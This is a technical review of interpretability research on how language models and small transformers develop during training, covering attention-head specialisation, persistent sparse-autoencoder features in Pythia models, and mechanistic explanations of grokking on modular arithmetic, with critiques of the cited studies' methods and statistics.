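Using a penalty to suppress syntactic attention throughout training removed the abrupt rise in grammatical accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that syntactic attention contributes to the rise, especially since models with more of it were not generally better across seeds. But the penalty also discourages attention to some of the most informative words in a sentence, many of them nearby, so the poorer grammar could come partly from losing that information.

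Encouraging syntactic attention helped early in training but hurt the model later. Chen and colleagues argue that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which appears at about step 6,000 when a penalty suppresses syntactic attention. This would explain why brief suppression helped. However, the gain was small, and they had chosen the 3,000-step setting because it gave the lowest loss at this checkpoint. The advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Lifting the penalty at around step 6,000, while the other strategy was appearing, produced the worst models. When suppression lasted longer, syntactic attention never rose abruptly.

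The experiment shows that specialised attention can affect what a model learns next, but it does not test for an earlier shared phase. The score uses only the best head for each grammatical link, so it would rise in the same way whether those heads had split from a common pattern or had never been alike.

### Heads that matter early and then lose influence

A head's importance can also decline after it has specialised. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's vectors for the same word in two sentences and tested how well this distance predicted human judgements of how related the meanings were.

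Pythia-14M, the smallest model, came close to its final performance by step 2,000 of 143,000. As performance improved, two heads in the same layer, (3,1) and (3,2), began to attend to the informative adjective. Rivière and Trott then set each head's query and key matrices to zero at every checkpoint, so that it spread its attention evenly. Disabling (3,1) hurt performance mainly early in training, and disabling (3,2) mainly later, which Rivière and Trott tentatively call "passing the baton". Disabling both had a more consistent effect throughout training.

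Heads (3,1) and (3,2) had not learned the same rule, although their overlapping uses in the original sentences made it look as if they shared a pattern before one took over. In "marinated lamb", the adjective is also the previous word, so a head that tracks adjectives and a head that attends to the previous word both attend to "marinated". When the researchers inserted "sort of" before the noun, (3,1) still attended to the adjective, but (3,2) attended mostly to "of".

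In Pythia-410M, which has 16 times as many heads, disabling selected heads had an effect about 30 times smaller, and by the last layer the effect was no different from that of disabling comparison heads. Rivière and Trott suggest that the heads' functions overlap. If so, removing one head at a time could miss a shared role, because other heads with the same role would compensate. A better test would remove several similar heads together at each checkpoint and compare the damage with the sum of their separate effects.

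## Features that form early in language models and persist

All the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same vector, so researchers can also study the vector's contents without identifying which heads produced them. Stecher and colleagues did this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They concluded that about 50 features in each model form early and persist, and that most of the other features end up linked to them.

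### Finding features and following them

A vector in Pythia-160M consists of 768 numbers, and a single one of them rarely corresponds to a recognisable property of the text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates each vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + Σ a(f)d(f).

Here d(f) is the direction of feature f, a(f) is how strongly the feature fires on the current token, and b is a constant vector. An encoder computes the firing strengths from x, and the directions form the decoder. For Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues allowed 32 of the 49,152 features to fire on each token. A feature's firing pattern shows what it responds to, and its direction determines how the feature changes the vector and therefore the model's predictions.

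The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each of four layers at seven checkpoints. An SAE numbers its features in arbitrary order, so feature 12 at one checkpoint does not correspond to feature 12 at the next. To match features between checkpoints, the researchers correlated their firing strengths on the same 20,000 tokens, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose old feature A has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with new features X and Y, and old feature B has correlations of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. Pairing A with X and B with Y gives a total of 1.0, while pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.6. The algorithm therefore chooses the second pairing, even though A correlates more strongly with X than with Y.

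The researchers rejected pairs with a correlation below 0.5 and ignored features that fire on fewer than 0.5% of tokens. They call a feature persistent if a chain of matches covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0 (steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000).

### What was present at step 1,000

By this rule, Pythia-160M has 51 persistent features and Pythia-410M has 49. By step 1,000, 37 (73%) of these were present in Pythia-160M and 29 (59%) in Pythia-410M. The smaller model's loss was still above 5 at that step, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. Roughly a third of the persistent features in each model were already weakly active at step 0.

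The rule favours early features, because a feature that first appears after step 40,000 cannot be present at four checkpoints, however stable it is. Stecher and colleagues point out that a stricter rule, requiring a feature to be present at all six checkpoints, selects an even earlier set. The 37 features in Pythia-160M that meet this rule had necessarily formed by step 1,000, because that is the first checkpoint.

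The analysis also used no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, so these features could have formed at any time in that interval. Pythia's public checkpoints at steps 128, 256 and 512 could narrow this down.

The paper reports that features form, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Part of this difference could come from the spacing of the checkpoints. The first interval between checkpoints lasts 1,000 steps, while the later ones average 28,400. If mismatches between SAEs made the same number of features look new at every comparison, the rate per step would be about 28 times as high in the first interval as in the later ones.

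The raw counts are better evidence. Counting a new feature once for every token on which it fires gives Pythia-160M 1.29 million events in the first interval and about 245,000 in the other five combined. The early burst of change therefore seems real, although the first interval is the only one that starts from an untrained network.

### How containment links features

The links between features depend on which tokens they fire on. If T(u) is the set of tokens on which feature u fires, the containment of v in u is

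|T(u) ∩ T(v)| / |T(v)|,

which is the share of v's tokens on which u also fires. For example, if v fires on 200 tokens and u fires on 150 of them, the containment is 0.75. Stecher and colleagues link u to v if u fires on more tokens overall, the containment exceeds a threshold, and the link reappears in at least 80% of random resamples of the tokens. They choose the threshold so that chance should produce no more than about ten links.

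They also require the two features to fire together at least twice as often as they would by chance. However, the published formula divides the containment by the firing rates of both features instead of by u's alone. If v fires on 1% of tokens and is unrelated to u, the result is 100 instead of 1, so the condition as written excludes almost nothing.

A feature counts as linked to the persistent set if a chain of links leads to it from a persistent feature. At the end of training, 1,535 of the 2,408 active features in Pythia-160M (64%) and 2,164 of the 4,114 in Pythia-410M (53%) were linked in this way. Such a chain can be a weak connection. If 75% of feature w's tokens lie within feature v's, and 75% of v's lie within feature u's, w and u may still have no token in common.

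Links in the hierarchy show which features tend to fire in overlapping contexts. A link doesn't necessarily mean that one feature is a narrower version of another. For example, one persistent feature fires on words that open a sentence, such as "Although", "Despite" and "However". Only three of the features linked to it are more specific versions of the same idea, and another is for past-tense verbs. Broad features also have more opportunity to overlap with others.

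In Pythia-160M, the linked share rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end of training, and the number of linked features grew from 987 to 1,535. About half of the increase in share came between steps 80,000 and 120,000, when it rose from 44.8% to 61.7%. The number of linked features barely changed in that period, from 1,396 to 1,415, but the total number of active features fell from 3,115 to 2,295. Most of the drop was in layer 11, which lost 573 of its 612 active features. The vectors in that layer had become concentrated in a few dimensions, and the SAE could no longer represent them well.

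### What happens when the persistent features are gone

To test how much the persistent features matter, the researchers removed these features' contributions in all four layers at once and measured the increase in loss. For comparison, they removed about the same number of less persistent features that came from the same layers and also contained many other features. They also removed a third group, matched by layer and firing rate, whose features contained no others. The table shows the increase in loss with 95% intervals.

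| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent, containing others | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Containing no others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

An increase of 0.90 is large, since it cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by about 60%. But in Pythia-160M, the intervals for the first two groups overlap considerably. The groups could still differ, so the difference needs its own interval. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for the difference of 0.33 would be about −0.2 to 0.8, which includes zero. The researchers used the same 32 passages for both groups, so a paired comparison might give a narrower interval, but the paper does not report one.

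The paper also reports that the persistent features in Pythia-160M have about 91 times the effect of the features that contain no others. This ratio is meaningless because it divides 0.90 by an estimate that is slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

The evidence for persistence is stronger in Pythia-410M, where the intervals are far apart. However, features that contain no others matter more in that model than less persistent features that contain others, so a high place in the hierarchy does not by itself make a feature important. Firing rate could also explain part of persistent features' advantage, because the researchers did not match the first two groups on it. Features with broad firing patterns are much more likely to survive. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter at step 1,000 lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter.

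In Pythia-160M, nearly all of the rise in loss from removing the persistent features comes from features that have little to do with meaning. A language model used to label the 51 persistent features gave fairly confident labels, such as discourse markers and word endings, to 32 of them but not to the other 19. Many of those 19 fire at byte boundaries, where the tokeniser has split a rare character into pieces. Removing the 19 raised the loss by 0.91 (0.06 to 2.55), while removing the 32 raised it by 0.001 (−0.31 to 0.17).

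Stecher and colleagues argue that their result holds even without the byte-level features, but in these figures the remaining features have no measurable effect. The interpretable features could still matter if other features compensate for their absence, but detecting that would take a different experiment.

### Firing patterns settle before directions

Stecher and colleagues also found that the inputs that activate a persistent feature stabilise before its effect on the output does. At step 1,000, the features' firing patterns already correlated strongly with the final ones, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final directions. Replacing the final directions with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the features altogether.

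This comparison is uneven because the researchers selected features whose firing patterns matched from one checkpoint to the next, but did not require their directions to match. They would have excluded a feature that kept its direction but changed its firing pattern.

A feature can also change direction without changing its effect. If training rotates all the vectors in a layer and the later layers adjust to the rotation, every feature gets a new direction while the predictions stay the same. The old directions would then no longer match the features in the final model, even though each feature had the same effect throughout.

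*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such rotations can matter. The researchers studied the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last vector into a score for each possible next token. On a test of subject–verb agreement, Pythia-1B's vectors from step 1,000 gave 80% accuracy with the readout from that step and 92.5% with the final readout. When the researchers rotated the final readout to match the earlier one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 57%.

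Another method gave the same order of events in Pythia-410M. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) initialised each checkpoint's SAE from the previous one, so that each feature kept the same index. They judged a feature's meaning by the examples that activated it most strongly, and found that features' directions continued to drift after their meanings had settled. This initialisation could make meanings look more stable than they are, but a control experiment suggested that the features' convergence was not an artefact of it.

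If firing patterns settle early, they might predict which features will persist. Stecher and colleagues trained a classifier on six properties of each feature's firing at step 1,000. When it compared a feature that would persist with one that would not, it ranked the persistent one higher about four times out of five. But only 4 of its 37 top-ranked features in Pythia-160M were among the 37 it was meant to find, a precision of about 11%.

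Random choice would have found 0.4 persistent features on average, so the classifier did pick up a real signal. But only 37 of the 3,198 features persist, so even a good ranking places many others above them. The top 370, a list ten times as long, contains about 17 of the 37, which is less than half.

### Would another SAE find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same part of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the SAEs' starting weights. 42% of the features in one had a close counterpart in the other. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. A feature can therefore seem to disappear between checkpoints even if the model has not changed.

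The 42% does not apply directly to the study of persistent features, which used a different matching rule. However, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs agree more after longer training. Theirs trained on 8 billion tokens, while those in the persistent-features study trained for 4,000 steps on 64 vectors each, or 256,000 in total, so they may agree less. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other random seeds and found that the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%. This suggests that the size of the set is stable across seeds, but does not show that the set contains the same features each time.

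Reproducibility could also explain why persistent features matter more. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. They then removed either some of the features that almost always reappeared or, to allow for differences in firing rate, four times as many of those that almost never did. Removing the reproducible features did much more harm.

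Persistent features may be important simply because SAEs reliably find important features, regardless of when they formed. Researchers could test this by training several SAEs on the final checkpoint and comparing persistent features with less persistent ones that reappear equally often across those SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that fail to reappear, taken together, cover similar regions of the vector space in different SAEs. A feature that seems to disappear may therefore be part of a region that the next SAE divides differently, rather than noise.

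### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids having to match features between checkpoints by using a single list of features for all of them. Each feature has one firing strength per token, shared by all the checkpoints, and a separate direction vector for each checkpoint. The vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, 20 of them from before step 10,000. Some features existed at initialisation, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Others began to form mainly around step 1,000. Most features also changed direction sharply at about that time, leaving their earlier and later directions nearly perpendicular.

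One proposal is that training has a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase. Early in training, the models' predictions quickly match the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens in ordinary text. The loss approaches the lowest value a model could reach using these frequencies alone. Most new features start to form after that.

The boundary between the phases is blurry, and Ge and colleagues say only that training "can be roughly divided" in this way. Some features appear abruptly and others gradually. In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the previous token arise between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, but induction features mostly arise between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tend to peak later, but the correlation is weak: 0.31 in a sample of 100 features, which means complexity explains only about a tenth of the variation. Step 1,000 is therefore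 closer to the start of feature formation than to its end.

Most features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that lasts from step 1,000 to the end is present in 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, so persistence is common by this measure. This is hard to reconcile with a special set of about 50 features in the same family of models. Separately trained SAEs probably miss many lasting features. A crosscoder makes persistence easier to find because it assigns each feature one firing pattern for all checkpoints, but for the same reason it cannot test whether firing patterns settle before directions.

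Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to find which features matter for subject–verb agreement at different points in training. Pythia-1B's accuracy on this task rose from near 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much removing it would change the model's preference for the correct verb, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect.

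Bayazit and colleagues compared three checkpoints and found that early features often detected particular tokens, such as the ending "-ans", while later ones detected groups such as prepositions or plural nouns for people. Some features mattered at all three checkpoints, but others mattered only at the last, long after accuracy had stopped improving, so later training does more than adjust the early features. The researchers do not propose a statistical phase, and they deliberately chose checkpoints where the model was changing, so their comparison cannot show how sharp any boundary between phases is.

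Xu and colleagues describe three phases, with features for single tokens present from the start and those for broader concepts forming later. They found that most features formed gradually.

He et al. give the most precise date, but only for the readout, not the middle layers. Their crosscoder, which used the readout's weights, showed the most reorganisation between steps 512 and about 1,600 in three sizes of Pythia. The learning rate finishes its initial increase, or warm-up, at step 1,430, so the training schedule might influence the timing. Halving the warm-up in a model with 31 million weights did not change when the readout's features peaked, but they trained only one such model. In OLMo-2-7B, the readout changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but the peak was not statistically significant.

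Their results also complicate the idea of a purely statistical phase, because a model can already have learned other things while its predictions still look like simple word statistics. At step 512, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's last vector whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

### Why persistent features are not a shared head pattern

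Heads share a pattern when several of them do the same thing at the same time, whereas a persistent feature keeps roughly the same firing pattern over the course of training. A feature could persist even if different heads produced it at different stages, because the SAE takes only the combined vector as input. Several heads could also read from the same positions for a while without producing a lasting feature.

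The argument from permutation symmetry does not apply to features either. An SAE's features can be reordered, as heads can, but this is a property of the SAE and is not evidence of how the model itself developed.

To connect the head and feature accounts, researchers would have to record attention patterns and features at the same checkpoints, including several before step 1,000, and remove groups of heads to see which features weaken. If heads with a shared attention pattern supported the same persistent features at first and different ones later, the two accounts would describe the same change.

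## What happens inside a model that groks

Researchers know which algorithm the trained model uses for modular addition, so they can measure when it forms. Much of the algorithm is in place before test accuracy rises. Researchers are less sure why it takes so long to form.

### The original observation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small two-layer transformer on half of all possible division problems modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. Test loss rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000.

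The delay before a model generalises depends strongly on the amount of training data. In a task on permutations of five objects, the model had to train on roughly a quarter of the questions to generalise in the time available. Near that limit, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose more nearly together, with little delay between them.

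### Adding by rotation

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. The model has four attention heads and a feedforward layer of 512 neurons. It reads a, b and an equals sign, then scores each possible answer c. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of a and b, using the whole training set at every step, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.

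The model places numbers on a circle. For a frequency k, it represents a by the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the remainder takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The embedding matrix supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The attention and feedforward layers combine them using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

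and the matching one for the sine. The output matrices then give each answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder.

The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 shows the steps. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, or 102.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62. With k = 2 these neighbours score −0.22, and with k = 3 they score −0.90. Over the three frequencies, the correct answer scores 3 in total and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

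Using several frequencies matters even more with a modulus of 113, because a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998. The model in the main run used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each gives high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores separates the correct answer from the rest.

Nanda and colleagues tested this description by removing parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly hurting performance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded almost entirely to a single frequency.

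### Restricted and excluded loss

A Fourier transform rewrites the model's scores as a sum of waves in a and b. The restricted loss is the loss when the researchers keep only the constant term and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the model would do with the rotation circuit alone.

To calculate the excluded loss, researchers delete only the key frequencies and measure the loss on the training questions, which shows how well the model could answer them without the circuit. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing the five key ones does them little harm. Both measures use the frequencies of the finished model, so researchers can calculate them only after training, on saved checkpoints.

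In the main run, these measures divided training into three phases.

| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the training loss is also flat, so ordinary loss curves don't show the circuit forming. The excluded loss rises, which means the model's answers to the training questions increasingly depend on the rotation circuit. The sum of squared weights falls slowly in this phase and steeply during cleanup.

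Test accuracy stays low because the memorised solution also contributes to the scores on test questions, where it is wrong. Suppose the circuit gives the correct answer a lead of 4, while the memorised solution gives some wrong answer a lead of 6, so the model answers wrongly. If these leads gradually change to 5 and 4, the model answers correctly. When many test questions cross this point at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though the leads change gradually.

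Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, repeated the measurements on 29 transformers that grokked addition modulo 97. On average, the restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 1,970 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, and the excluded loss was halfway through its rise about 1,030 steps before. The circuit therefore starts to work before the memorised answers are gone, but the two changes overlap more than readers might expect from the names of the phases.

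### A cheaper circuit under weight decay

Early explanations of the delay focused on the overall size of the weights. According to *Omnigrok* (2022), networks with large weights can fit the training data without generalising, and the weights take a long time to shrink to a size at which the test loss is also low.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, looked instead at how efficient each circuit is, meaning how small its weights can be while producing the same scores. Once a model answers every training question correctly, it can still lower its loss by making its scores more extreme, but this usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit at the expense of the other. The delay arises if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. In a simulation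 with two fixed lookup tables in place of circuits, grokking appeared only when both conditions held.

Memorising should become less efficient as the training set grows, because each extra answer adds to the weight size needed to memorise but not to the weight size needed for the rule. If the rule needed a squared weight size of 1,500 and each memorised answer added 1, the rule would need smaller weights than memorising only for training sets of more than 1,500 questions. Varma and colleagues tested this assumption on transformers. As the dataset grew, models trained on random labels, which they can only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same scores, but models that used the rotation circuit did not.

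The theory also led to an untested prediction. If a model that has grokked continues training on a very small part of the data, memorising should become the more efficient solution again. Varma and colleagues found that test accuracy did fall from 100% to nearly zero once the subset was small enough. The critical size was almost the same for every strength of weight decay, as expected if weight decay penalises both circuits alike. Near that size, at least 6 of 200 new runs settled at partial test accuracy, 83% in one example.

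This is good evidence about which solution the model ends up with, but weaker evidence about how long the delay lasts, because the theory assumes that the general circuit is slow to learn. Varma and colleagues list the cause of that slowness as an open question.

### Features that change late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a reason for the slowness. A network can sometimes fit its training data while its weights hardly move. Its output is then approximately

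f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀)·(w − w₀),

where w₀ stands for the starting weights. The gradients ∇f(w₀) act as a fixed set of features, and training only adjusts how much each one counts. This is lazy training. In rich training, the features themselves change.

Multiplying the network's output by a large constant α makes training lazier. With α = 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to change the output by a given amount, so the features barely change. If the initial features are poorly suited to the task, the network can fit the training examples without generalising. It then generalises only once the features have changed.

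The researchers worked this out for a network that learns the square of one combination of D input numbers. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns features needs only on the order of D. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100. Grokking is possible when the number of training examples is between these limits. In their experiments, raising α lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay. Changing α alone also eliminated grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

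These results suggest that the size of the weights is less fundamental than it seemed. Large initial weights also make training lazy, which would explain why they go together with grokking. In some of Kumar and colleagues' runs, the weights grew while the network grokked. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight size and delay as unclear. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as the result of a poor initialisation, which one can correct by shrinking the starting weights or scaling up the target values.

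### Attention without a gradient

A third account is specific to transformers. Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, argue that the feedforward layer memorises the answers before attention has learned where to read. The gradient for an attention score is at most

C √loss,

where C depends on the feedforward layer and the value matrix. If C stays the same and the loss falls from 1 to 0.0001, this limit becomes 100 times smaller. Attention then stops improving until weight decay has weakened the feedforward layer so much that the memorised answers start to fail and the loss rises again.

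They derive a minimum length for this wait of

(2/λ) log(M/R).

Here λ is the fraction by which weight decay reduces the squared size of the feedforward weights at each step, M is their size after memorisation, and R is the size below which they can no longer hold the memorised answers. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, λ is about 0.002, and shrinking the weights to a third of their size takes about 1,100 steps.

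Actual delays are much longer than the formula predicts. Mehendale and Chopra used the same settings, and their transformers fitted the training data by step 250, but none reached 95% test accuracy before step 6,500. Weight decay alone would shrink the weights more than 500-fold in that time, so the gradient must keep restoring them.

In experiments on modular addition, Hidajat and colleagues found that the attention gradient did fall by orders of magnitude after memorisation, and that attention moved to the two numbers being added before test accuracy rose. They then added a penalty that pulls attention towards those numbers however low the loss is. The model grokked earlier, and up to a point the delay shrank in proportion to the penalty's strength. This shows that attention can delay grokking, although the penalty requires knowing in advance which tokens matter.

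Other tests show that attention is only part of the problem. When the researchers fixed attention on the two numbers from the start but did not control the size of the feedforward weights, the model generalised only partially. The model also has little to learn about where to attend in the three-token format of Nanda and colleagues, because evenly spread attention already gives each number a third of the weight.

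### Weight decay as a clock

Both the efficiency account and the attention account imply that a model takes longer to generalise when weight decay is weaker. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) derives this relation from the error that remains due to weight decay after a network has fitted its data. The theory covers networks trained on squared error in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by cᴰ, for some constant D.

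The network's output can change in many directions. For each one, an eigenvalue Λ measures how strongly small changes to the weights move the output that way. If the features stayed fixed, weight decay would leave the fraction

Dλ/(Λ + Dλ)

of the target unlearned, where λ is now a rescaled weight decay. With D = 2 and λ = 1, a direction with Λ = 98 misses its target by 2%, and one with Λ = 2 misses it by 50%. The largest relative errors are thus in the directions that the current features represent worst.

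The remaining error then changes the features. It can increase Λ in directions that the task needs, while weight decay pulls Λ back down. When weight decay is weak, doubling it leaves about twice the error and makes the features change about twice as fast. The number of steps until the network generalises should therefore be proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the ordinary weight decay.

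To test this, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 feedforward networks and 1,890 one-block transformers on addition modulo 23. No two networks of the same type had the same combination of learning rate η and weight decay λ. The theory does not strictly apply to the transformers, because attention and layer normalisation break its assumption about scaling, but the number of steps they took to reach 80% test accuracy still followed 1/(ηλ). Among the transformers that grokked, the median of ηλ times this number of steps was 0.92. With η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, that is about 9,200 steps, and doubling either setting would halve the time.

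The figure of 0.92 does not hold in other set-ups. Mehendale and Chopra trained their transformers on a smaller share of the possible questions, with a different loss and optimiser. With ηλ at 0.001, test accuracy reached 95% between steps 6,500 and 21,000, so the product of ηλ and the number of steps ranged from 6.5 to 21. These runs differed only in their random seeds, so ηλ sets only a rough timescale. Pracher and colleagues' sweep cannot show this variation because every transformer used the same seed and the same split of the data.

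The scaling also does not prove that features change. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models with fixed features can grok, and that theoretical work on such models yields the same 1/(ηλ) law. Their more specific evidence comes from 40 pairs of feedforward networks. For the first 3,000 steps, they pushed one network in each pair towards the feature structure of an already trained network, then trained both in the same way. The pushed networks reached 50% test accuracy after 13,528 steps on average, and the others after 20,200.

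### Weight matrices narrow to a few directions

Mehendale and Chopra asked how many singular directions of each weight matrix the model needs. They kept only the strongest k directions of one matrix, left the rest of the model unchanged, and looked for the smallest k that changed the model's outputs by no more than 10%. They measured outputs rather than predictions because, once the model scores the correct answer far above the others, it can lose many directions and still predict correctly.

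This number was between 27 and 53, depending on the matrix, three thousand steps before the transformers reached 95% test accuracy, when accuracy averaged 16%. It had fallen to 11–17 when accuracy reached 95%, and it ended at 8–13. For three of the four matrices, the number was halfway through its fall when accuracy was about 60%.

The rotation circuit explains the final numbers fairly well. The embedding matrices mostly used about four frequencies, and each frequency needs one direction for the cosine and one for the sine, for a total of about eight directions. The narrowing happened at about the same time as excluded loss rose, which is consistent with the model losing its memorised answers.

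Effective rank, which weights each direction by its strength, fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. That held whether the model grokked early or late. In models that memorised without grokking, effective rank fell by 15–23%, compared with 60% in those that grokked.

If low rank caused grokking, limiting the rank from the start should make it happen sooner. To limit a matrix to rank r, the researchers wrote it as the product of two smaller matrices with a shared dimension of r. This changes training even when r is large enough to impose no limit, so they used a full-rank product as the control. For the feedforward input matrix, the control grokked after 14,100 steps on average, compared with 14,350 steps with a rank limit of 32. Only four of five runs grokked with a limit of 24, and three of five with a limit of 16. Limiting the rank of the embedding matrix stopped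 15 of 20 runs from grokking.

These results are evidence against low rank being the cause of grokking. They are less decisive about whether a gradual narrowing causes it, because a model may need spare directions while the circuit is forming. The experiment also had only five runs per setting, and the onset varied by thousands of steps between runs, so it could have missed a small speed-up.

### Grokking without weight decay

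Power and colleagues' famous run used no weight decay, and neither did the networks in which Kumar and colleagues saw the weights grow. Nanda and colleagues' transformers, however, did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Training length may explain part of the disagreement, since Nanda and colleagues' main run lasted 40,000 steps and Power and colleagues saw very little generalisation before step 100,000.

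Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. Grokking would then be slower without weight decay but still possible. This agrees with the observation in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) that the move from lazy to rich training tends to come much later and less sharply without weight decay.

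In other cases weight decay hardly affects the timing. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a feedforward network on squared error, and it reached 95% test accuracy after 12,700 steps without weight decay and after 13,400 steps with a weight decay of 0.1. Under the 1/(ηλ) law, the delay should grow without limit as weight decay approaches zero.

The spectral theory needs another source of error in such cases, because its formula implies that every direction with a positive Λ is fully learned when λ is zero. Some error may remain because the network has not quite finished fitting its data. In Mehendale and Chopra's main feedforward runs, training accuracy was still only 97.8% at step 8,000, so the remaining error could still change the features. Kumar and colleagues' account fits these cases more easily, since it requires only that the features start out unsuitable and change slowly. The attention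 account cannot apply to these networks because they have no attention, although it may still describe an additional delay in transformers.

Instability in the optimiser is another possible explanation. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, describe earlier work in which grokking coincided with repeated swings between stable and unstable training, known as slingshots. They found that oscillations in the training loss during the first 400 steps helped predict whether a transformer would generalise within 10,000 steps. However, they counted every model that generalised as grokking, so this is little evidence about the delay before generalisation. Grokking also does not require slingshots, since Kumar and colleagues observed it with plain gradient descent, and most of Varma and colleagues' runs had no slingshots.

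Changing the architecture can shorten the delay on the same task. Mehendale and Chopra's feedforward network grokked after about 1,670 steps instead of 12,480 when they wrote its first matrix as a product of two matrices, with no limit on the rank. But the same change to the transformer's feedforward input matrix delayed grokking from 10,500 to 14,100 steps.

A product of two full-rank matrices can represent the same functions as a single matrix, so the same solutions were available in both versions. The versions differed in the path training took and in how heavily weight decay penalised each solution. Mehendale and Chopra argue that the extra penalty was negligible in the feedforward network, where weight decay was only 0.01, but strong in the transformer, where it was 1. If so, the feedforward network sped up because its weights moved differently during training, and comparing the two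 circuits' efficiency would not have predicted the speedup.

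## Head specialisation and grokking compared

Verma recorded attention patterns in transformers as they grokked, so head specialisation and grokking can be compared in the same runs. The heads became more alike and then less alike, but the results don't establish whether this is closely related to grokking.

### What the heads do in models that grok

The main experiment consists of 50 runs on addition modulo 97 with a weight decay of 1. In the run that Verma describes in most detail, the mean similarity of the heads' attention patterns rises from 0.93 to 0.995 around when the model groks. It later falls to 0.88 while test accuracy holds. Across all 50 runs, the median similarity rises between epochs 100 and 200, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The heads diverge between epochs 1,000 and 3,000, much more in some runs than in others.

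This looks like a shared phase followed by specialisation, but strong weight decay could also have raised the similarity between heads by spreading each head's attention more evenly. The share of attention on the two numbers would distinguish these cases. It would be close to 1 if every head had learned to read them and about 2/3 if every head attended evenly.

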